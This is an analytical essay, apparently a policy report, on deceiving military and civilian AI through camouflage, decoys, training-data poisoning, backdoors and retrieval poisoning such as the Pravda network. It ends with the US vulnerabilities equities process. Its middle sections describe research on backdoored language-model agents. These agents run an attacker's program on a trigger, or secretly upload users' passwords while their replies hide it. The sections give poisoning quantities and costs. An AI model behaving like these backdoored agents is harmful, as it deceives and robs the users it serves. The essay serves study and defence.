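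In the test of human perception, participants only chose which of three methods best matched the reference area. They picked the new method in 53% of cases for the first kind of camouflage and 85% for the second. They did not search for hidden vehicles under time pressure, as an analyst would.

The physical test was also modest. Fang and colleagues projected the edited images onto 3D-printed cars and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but the test did not show that the pattern would work at a distance, in different weather or from other angles. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or different viewpoints.

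### What is lost on the way to the battlefield

The most detailed public study of this loss in a military setting is an older paper, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The team worked at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the Pentagon. They imagined an army trying to hide a valuable object from American cameras, radar and signals interception, and tested attacks on each.

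To test camera-based detection, the RAND team put patches on a Jeep and along its route, drove it through high desert and filmed it from a drone. The attack assumed full knowledge of the three detectors. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they interfered with the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field, and ruled out patches on moving vehicles.

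Woo and Lee's later results weaken that last conclusion, because their roof sheet worked on moving cars from 40 metres. The limit is how many pixels the pattern fills, and altitude matters only because it affects that number. The RAND conclusion remains much more convincing for the team's own comparison, an aircraft at 25,000 feet and 250 kilometres away.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that, at 30 frames of video a second, an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames still fails about once every 3.3 seconds, which could be enough for software to follow the vehicle. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

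The losses add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pattern has an 80% chance of fooling the model its designers own. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it also fools the enemy's unknown model. It then has a 50% chance of surviving dust, distance and bad light, and a 50% chance that no second sensor contradicts the result. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

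0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.08, or 8%.

A paper that tests only the first step would report 80%. The attacker can improve any step, and doubling the transfer rate from 40% to 80% would double the final figure from 8% to 16%. But improving one step cannot make up for a very low chance of success at another.

A second sensor, such as infrared or radar, may be the hardest obstacle for printed patterns. The roof sheets and the repainted cars were both tested with colour images, so their success is little evidence that they would work against these sensors. A thermal camera records heat and radar records reflected radio waves, neither of which depends much on the colours of a printed sheet. Zhang and colleagues expect that a printed patch would not fool radar or signals interception, and that attackers would struggle to deceive cameras, radar and signals interception at once.

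Combining sensors helps only if the software does it well. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, even though the car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded the tracking history each time. The RAND team recommends systems that keep following an object even when its label changes. An attacker who could make the label change repeatedly would gain much less against such a system.

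### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. Around the same time, Ukraine began using a version of its Neptune missile against targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone, a defence news site, that the missile flies to a set location, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a stored image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres could prevent a match by breaking up the aircraft's heat outline.

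Business Insider reported at the time that it was unclear whether putting tyres on aircraft wings would work. Russia evidently thought it worth continuing, because DroneXL (2024) reported in October that bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

A month earlier, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, had given the idea some support in a public discussion. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore calls the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and says that, with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

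The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated Moore's remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. However, Moore did not name Russia in the passage and was arguing that troops need to be able to update their models quickly. The remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse computer vision. It does not establish that they saved a bomber or that Ukraine's missiles use the kind of model Moore had in mind, since a seeker can compare a target with a stored image without using a trained model.

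Outsiders also cannot work out the tyres' effect from aircraft losses. Liang (2025) reported in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* that drones launched from inside Russia destroyed an estimated 11 strategic bombers in June 2025. That raid tested the tyres only if the drones relied on automatic recognition and the aircraft they hit had tyres laid on them.

The tyres are still a useful example because nobody needed a copy of an enemy's model to think of them. Most detectors train on pictures of aircraft without tyres laid on top, so an unusual appearance alone can cause an error. Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which might draw missiles away from real ones. One Russian naval base has a painted submarine with a fake structure on top.

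### Decoy drones and a false radio call

The clearest large-scale deception in the war in Ukraine targets air defence. Russia sends unarmed drones alongside armed ones in its attacks. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes a small object look larger. On radar, the decoys look enough like armed Shahed drones that defenders have to treat them as threats.

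Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys, and says each cost less than $10,000. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least fifty times the decoy's price. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone. The attacker could then be spending up to four times as much on each decoy as the defender spends to shoot it down, though the defender still loses time and attention. Ukraine also makes decoys to wear down Russian defences.

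These drones produce false signals. The lens changes the radar return itself rather than exploiting a flaw in a trained model, so a human operator looking at the same return could make the same mistake.

Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, also describes a much smaller deception. In January 2025, nobody there knew who held a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the position.

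Maurin thinks armies should apply the same method to the whole automated chain that finds and classifies targets, but warns that its effect there is "my proposal, not an observed result". The soldiers who left the bunker were humans reacting to a voice, and some targeting chains are not automated. Maurin's warning is especially credible because he founded a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to claim more. The same warning applies to the PLA's exercise with decoy guns.

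### Do real attackers need any of this?

Sceptics of adversarial machine learning accept that models have these weaknesses but object that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) pointed to abundant evidence that real attackers of AI systems use simple tactics. They argued that this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against the more mathematical attacks.

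Later work has not overturned that finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) again reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade software that detects intruders on computer networks. Attackers usually cannot see the model's weights or freely send it queries. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that someone who has already broken into a system will often find a conventional cyberattack more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most real applications may not immediately need robust models, because designers can reduce the risk in other ways.

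The RAND team found the same pattern in audio. They tested ways to hide a speaker's identity from software that recognises voices in intercepted recordings. The software normally identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A well-known mathematical attack, which adds noise too faint for people to notice, reduced this to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32%. When the team sent mathematically altered and unaltered clips by radio, ordinary interference made both too noisy for transcription software to work.

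The comparison was somewhat unfair because the mathematical attack was designed to defeat transcription, not voice recognition. Zhang and colleagues also noted a newer attack that fooled voice recognition 70% to 100% of the time over the air, though mostly in quiet rooms with the speaker near the microphone. Still, a commander who can get a better result by lowering the audio quality has little reason to hire machine-learning specialists.

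Commercial products have also proved harder to fool than laboratory models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on the systems that car makers sell and found lower success rates than they had expected. One likely reason is that these systems store a sign's location once they detect it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to prevent every detection as the car approaches, while one who wants to create a false sign may need only a single detection. Wang and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two kinds of attack can exceed 93 percentage points.

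The same reasoning applies to a drone that tracks vehicles over time, so armies will probably get more from decoys than from hiding vehicles. A hidden truck has to stay hidden from every sensor on every pass, while a decoy is useful if it occupies one analyst, draws one missile or delays one decision.

Decoys can work even when the analyst recognises them as fakes, because checking them takes time. In another invented example, a detector finds 30 real trucks and an analyst takes a minute to check each one, or half an hour in total. If the enemy puts out 90 crude decoys that the detector also marks as trucks, the analyst may recognise every fake and still need two hours at the same pace. By then, some of the real trucks may have moved.

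Zhang and colleagues at RAND recognised that a flood of false detections could overwhelm analysts until their commanders had to ignore the AI. However, they studied only attacks that hide objects and left decoys for later work. Their scepticism therefore does not extend to decoys, the form of deception that armies most visibly use.

Cheap decoys have limits too. In 2024 General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone, because advanced algorithms would immediately filter it out. A useful decoy would have to imitate the aircraft's shape, signals and daily pattern of activity. That raises the price, and a decoy is much less useful if it costs nearly as much as its target.

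The evidence from ordinary crime may also lead us to underestimate what states would do. A fraudster who fails against one company can try an easier one, but an army may have to hide a specific missile launcher from a specific enemy. It can spend years on the problem, study captured equipment and keep any success secret. The sceptics have a strong case that mathematical evasion is rare and often unnecessary, but a well-funded military could still find a few valuable uses for it.

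### How retraining wears an attack out

An enemy that notices a deception can use it to make its model harder to fool. It confirms that an object was a fake, or that an apparent patch of grass was a truck, then labels the images correctly and adds them to the training data. It retrains the model and sends the new version to units in the field. The attacker is then using a pattern designed for a model that has been replaced.

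The RAND team demonstrated this with radar. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that returns a strong radar echo and appears as a bright spot in the image. When the team added simulated reflectors to vehicles, a detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score rose to 56. The bright spots would also attract attention, so they could lead the enemy to the vehicles they were meant to hide.

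Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack can be used only once if the enemy discovers it. They compare the contest to the one over radar and radio in the Second World War, when both sides were repeatedly surprised and whichever side recovered faster gained the advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing new software takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. How long it takes to notice an attack is unpredictable and depends on spot checks, automatic warnings and luck.

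Moore complained that if an update to handle tyres takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The moderator at CSIS mentioned a colleague's finding that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. Moore's command was therefore about to test tools from five companies that would let troops label new images and retrain a model without an engineer present.

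Successful camouflage could remain effective much longer than decoys. Decoys tend to be discovered, because a defender who shoots one down can examine the wreckage and label its signature. Maurin points out that a decoy may work when a system first encounters it, but a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. A truck that stays hidden provides no such examples, and the defender may never learn that the system missed it.

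Retraining also works only if decoys and real weapons differ in the sensor data. If a Luneburg lens gives a wooden drone the same radar return as an armed one, a model can't learn to separate them by that return, however many labelled examples it has. The defender then needs another measurement, such as speed, heat or sound. Once a model has learned to ignore decoys, the enemy can make real weapons look like decoys so that the model ignores them too.

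Training a detector to recognise one pattern does not fix the general weakness. The attacker can repeat the search on a newer substitute model, or design an adaptive attack against the new defence. The retrained radar detector had learned about only one size of reflector, placed at the centre of a vehicle, and the RAND team expected that larger reflectors, or more of them, could still hide a scene completely.

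A state can use tyres and foam drones every day because they are cheap, but it may want to save a calculated pattern for one important operation.

Fast retraining also carries a risk, because an army that updates its models with whatever it finds on the battlefield gets some of its training data from objects the enemy built and deliberately placed there.

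## Corrupting the data that an opponent's AI learns from or consults

Decoys enter an opponent's training data only if the opponent records and labels them. An attacker can also corrupt the data directly, by slipping bad examples into the training set, by using such examples to plant a backdoor that a trigger later activates, or by publishing false material where a finished system will look it up. The best evidence on all three methods comes from language models, which learn from and search the public web, where anyone can publish. There is much less evidence about military detectors, which learn mostly from private imagery.

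### Poisoned training data

Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of mostly public web pages. In post-training, developers use smaller, mostly private collections to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Image models are often trained in a similar way, first on general photographs and then on specialised pictures such as aerial views of vehicles.

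If an attacker relabels enough training pictures of a certain supply truck as buses, the model will learn to classify that truck as a bus. The error can occur whenever such a truck appears, without a trigger.

To poison public data, an attacker only has to publish something that a developer will collect. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys lapsed addresses can swap the pictures before a developer downloads them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could spend about $60 to poison roughly 40,000 images (0.01%) in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images.

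Text is harder to plant, because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would survive. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, without posting anything online. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and standard filters let through 5.5% of those. An attempt on a random page would therefore succeed with probability

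0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, but most attempts would fail only because the page had no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 successful posts, which a state could easily manage.

Corrupting a model's training data may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models learned the preference, but post-training on clean data removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

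To poison a military detector's private training pictures, an attacker needs an intruder or an insider, perhaps at a contractor that labels the pictures. The damage lasts until the developer finds the bad examples and retrains the detector. Defenders can trace where each picture came from and test the model on trusted examples kept out of the training data. Such a test reveals the mislabelled truck only if it includes a truck of that type.

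### How many documents a backdoor takes

A backdoor is harder to find because the defender's tests are unlikely to contain its trigger. But the attacker has to poison the training data and then also get the trigger into the finished model's input.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The largest model was therefore trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

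The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable its continuations were.

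The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 documents, but it worked in models of every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The attacker's workload depends on whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the text, poisoning the 600-million-parameter model would take about 7,000 such documents, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 155,000. The amount of clean text used to train large models would then protect their developers. If 250 documents are enough for both models, adding clean text gives no protection, and a larger collection offers more places to hide poisoned documents.

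Because an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them. An attacker can still get 250 past a filter that catches 99% by planting 25,000, which is a lot of work for one person but little for a government.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

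The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and it assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training set. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The 250-document figure also should not be combined directly with the estimate for web comments. A comment of the kind Graf and colleagues planted averages about 37 words, so it contains far less poisoned text than a document full of gibberish. They also found that having software rewrite the text, as some developers do, removes gibberish attacks.

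Anthropic published the study despite the risk of encouraging attackers. It argued that defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. It also believed that the main obstacle for attackers was getting their material into a training set, which the study did not make easier.

### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a dangerous behaviour in models that went through a full training process. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

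One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent would read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, and gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt. The table shows how often at least one attempt produced the malicious command.

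| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked much less well, at 3.2% and 0% in the largest model. The prose documents are therefore more effective as poison and also harder for a filter to recognise.

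The backdoor grew stronger with model size, whereas the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. One likely reason is that clean post-training includes many ordinary questions that can correct a general preference, but few or none that contain a secret trigger. The two experiments used different models and training, so this explanation is untested.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses of poison with the rare characters as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. This suggests that making a model take a harmful action requires far more poison than making it produce gibberish, at least with a trigger of that kind. But a 1.4% success rate might be enough for an attacker who needs to get into only one computer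 on a large network.

A supplier can plant a backdoor far more reliably than an outsider. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) played the part of a company that publishes a free model. Once the computer's date reached 2026, their agents did what the user asked and also uploaded the user's passwords and keys. They did so on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned the upload. A state could likewise use a date to keep a backdoor dormant until a planned operation.

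The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Using too many also caused problems for the attacker, because the agents misbehaved without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A supplier can control that ratio, but an outsider who slips examples into a small military training set may not know how many clean ones it contains.

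A backdoor can last as long as the model does and pass into new versions built from it. Replacing the model does not help if the developer trains the new one on the same poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues found no trace of their backdoor on 18 standard tests, but they caught it with software that inspects every command before it runs. The software flagged all the malicious uploads and 1.73% of legitimate commands. They tested it on only one kind of malicious command, so the result shows little about how well it would detect others.

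This defence works because an attacker who uses a stolen password issues a command that a monitor can inspect. But a detector with a backdoor that hides painted trucks would draw no box around one, so the monitor would have nothing to flag unless another sensor saw the truck.

### False material left for a system to find

Many chatbots and decision-support systems look things up before they answer. The software turns the user's question into a search, copies the most relevant documents into the model's input, and has the model answer from them. An attacker who writes a document that the search ranks highly can influence the answer without changing the model.

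Corrupting an AI's data takes less access than any other method. If the system searches the web, the attacker needs only a website, but if it searches a headquarters' own files, the attacker has to get a document into them, perhaps by letting the enemy capture or intercept it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which planting five documents per question made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

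The effect can begin as soon as the search engine lists the page and end when an operator removes it, unless other sites have copied it. Detection is also easier, because an analyst can read the documents behind an answer if the software keeps a record of them, which it does not always do. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, found that the model Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways and cited its sources in only one of them.

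### The Pravda network

The best-documented state-linked case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of its sites in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had about 150 sites a year later, including some 40 in Russian with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

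In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims and reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. This tactic became known as "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

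Accounts of the case often confuse training with search. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. Retrieved data is what a chatbot looks up to answer a question. A chatbot can repeat a false claim it has just found even if its training data contained nothing from the network.

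*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputed NewsGuard's figure. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland on a single day in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

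Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, and found little sign of deliberate manipulation. Their figures convincingly correct NewsGuard's, though 13 questions in English cannot settle how common the problem is. Their conclusion about manipulation is weaker, because a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects nobody else covers, and the result would look the same as a data void.

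GDI's October 2026 test shows how this could affect a military user. Russian state media falsely claimed that Russian troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI asked the model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the village. Some answers found no evidence for the claim, some reported it with or without a warning, and some stated it as fact. A decision-support system that drew on such an answer could put the front line in the wrong place.

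Across 128 answers from each model, Mistral repeated contested or false claims 71% of the time and Claude 70%. These rates include answers with a warning and apply only to topics that GDI chose because they lacked mainstream coverage. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. GDI also tested Claude with 191 sites blocked. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 searches without the block and in one search with it, but Claude's answers supported the claims about as often, possibly because other sites carried the same stories.

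*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, is the largest study of the Pravda network's influence. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.

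These citations were most common on well-documented topics, which counts against data voids as a general explanation. They did not increase before the vote, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly attributed them to how assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were also generally factual, so a citation of Russian state media measures exposure and does not mean that the assistant repeated a falsehood.

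People at war may see less need for such distinctions. Mukhina (2026) reported in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces described the flooding of chatbots with fake articles as a Russian attack.

There is good evidence that Russian material reaches people through chatbots that search the web. This evidence does not show that the Pravda network changed any model's weights, because the studies that measured citations tested chatbots connected to search. A better test would ask the same models the same questions with search turned off. The network's large output also does not prove what its publishers wanted, since cheap automated sites could serve several purposes. Some developers have taken precautions despite this uncertainty. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes removing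 the network's sites from the training data.

### A proposal for covert poisoning

The Pravda network feeds material to public chatbots. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argued that the United States should secretly poison the training data of enemy military AI. He was writing in a personal capacity.

Conti reasons that China and Russia increasingly depend on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that corrupted training data could make their drones misidentify American equipment. The United States would need few resources to do this, but the enemy would need many to find and remove the corrupted data. Even an enemy that found only some of it might lose confidence in its AI and go back to slower human decisions.

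The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must formally approve such an action and notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition and could begin in peacetime to prepare a future battlefield. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the Pentagon.

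Conti thinks the most effective method would be to use a compromised engineer working on the enemy's AI, though this would also be the hardest and riskiest. An attacker could also gain access through a foreign laboratory, a military contractor, an academic pipeline or a store of training data. The attacker could then introduce many small distortions over time, or a backdoor that works only under certain conditions.

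Conti thinks planners should follow three principles from the law of armed conflict, even though that law would not bind such an operation in peacetime. *Distinction* would mean corrupting only systems with a military purpose, such as a model that identifies vehicles for surveillance. *Proportionality* would mean avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, mainly by designing triggers that work only in clearly military situations. *Necessity* would require a concrete military advantage, and on this point Conti claims only that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

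Conti also concedes several risks. Enemies could poison American models, which rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. Poisoning could also damage trust in AI worldwide, which Conti considers acceptable in order to protect American troops.

### Who else uses the data

The principle of distinction is easiest to respect when an insider corrupts a military laboratory's private images, because nobody else trains on them. It is much harder to respect with shared sources such as academic datasets, which Conti's list of entry points could include.

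Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data as a military strategy could have profound implications for civilians who use the same data. They and McFaul had already raised the problem in a *Foreign Affairs* article. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, some military decision systems rely on public information, so armies may be tempted to flood social media with false signals or disrupt companies that sell satellite images. The three writers worried mainly that a deceived system could cause an unintended escalation. But a relief agency that plans its routes with those satellite images would also suffer, even if the targeted army noticed the deception and ignored the images.

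Sometimes an opponent's military uses the same AI systems as civilians. Bresnick and Probasco mention reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Poisoning such a model to mislead Iran would also poison it for its civilian customers. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) describes a similar problem with commercial data centres, which may become plausible targets because they run military AI alongside civilian services. Poisoned data is harder to contain than a bomb because the attacker cannot control who copies a poisoned web page. Years later, the page may enter the training data of an ally or of the attacker's own armed forces.

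This problem is worse if the number of poisoned documents needed to cause harm stays nearly constant as training data grows, because the same documents could then affect both a small military model and a huge civilian one. If harm required a percentage of the data, the amount of poison that affected the military model might be too diluted to affect the civilian one.

Conti proposes a trigger that only the enemy's military would encounter. The file-path experiment partly supports this, since the agents almost never misbehaved without a trigger. However, Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor worked just as well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a broader rule than the listed examples. A backdoor triggered by an enemy unit's name could likewise activate when a model reads a journalist's notes about that unit or a hospital's records of its wounded.

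A military-only trigger may still harm civilians. If poisoned data teaches an enemy's targeting model to confuse American trucks with buses, the model may also sometimes mark a real bus as a truck. The poisoning would then protect American troops but endanger bus passengers. Planners could reduce this risk by teaching the model to mistake the trucks for empty ground instead, but they would need to know a lot about the model to be confident of the result.

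They would also struggle to establish necessity. An attacker who poisons data in peacetime usually cannot test the finished model, and the enemy may clean the data or replace the model before a war begins. The poisoned data could start harming civilians immediately and never produce a military advantage.

Covert poisoning is easiest to justify when an insider poisons a model that only the enemy's military uses. Conti's legal argument is much less convincing for public data, because the attacker cannot choose whose AI will learn from it.

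### Planted backdoors and shared weaknesses

A state that plants a backdoor makes the weapon itself and chooses the trigger. Others cannot easily use the backdoor without knowing that trigger. If the backdoor exists only in an enemy's private model, revealing it would protect the enemy and hardly anyone else.

The tendency of models to pick up a hidden rule from a few hundred examples comes from the way they learn, so the state's own models share it. Other researchers can find it independently, and Souly and colleagues published their evidence for it. A state that discovered such a weakness first and kept it secret would leave its own side exposed, which changes the choice between concealing a flaw and revealing it.

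A backdoor planted in public data has features of both. The state made it, but civilian developers may build it into their models without knowing, and only the state can tell them which trigger to look for.

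## How governments decide whether to disclose a software flaw

A few governments have published rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw in ordinary software or keep it for intelligence and military use. Such a procedure is called an equities process, after the "equities," or interests, that different agencies have in the outcome. For example, military hackers may want to exploit a flaw in a router, while another department wants to protect the companies that bought the router.

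### The American process

The United States created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. For the first three years, most agencies ignored it. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that only the National Security Agency (NSA) was reviewing flaws then, and only internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

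The current public rules are in a charter from November 2017, in which the United States Government (2017) gave priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and it works in steps:

1. The agency that learns of a flaw sends a description to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
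2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five business days to say whether they agree and how the decision would affect their work.
4. If they disagree, their experts discuss the flaw, and a review board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days.

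The board has representatives from ten departments and agencies and none from outside the government. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department have obvious uses for secret flaws, though they also have systems to protect. The other six are Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State and the White House budget office.

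The charter lists questions for the board to consider. Some are about defence, such as how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how many users would install a fix. Others are about the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether agencies can get the same result another way. The board also considers the government's relations with companies and other countries.

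The charter gives no formula for weighing the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable one exists. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a faulty piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or bank machines, and a government board would know even less.

The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. If the board decides not to disclose a flaw, it reviews that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, the board must reconsider quickly.

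Zetter reports that the process exempts flaws from the board's review if an agency bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or obtained them from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The agency must still report each exempt flaw to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded.

The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds. A seller typically wants a non-disclosure agreement because it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The board may therefore never review some of the flaws that other attackers are most likely to have.

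### Thirty-nine disclosures

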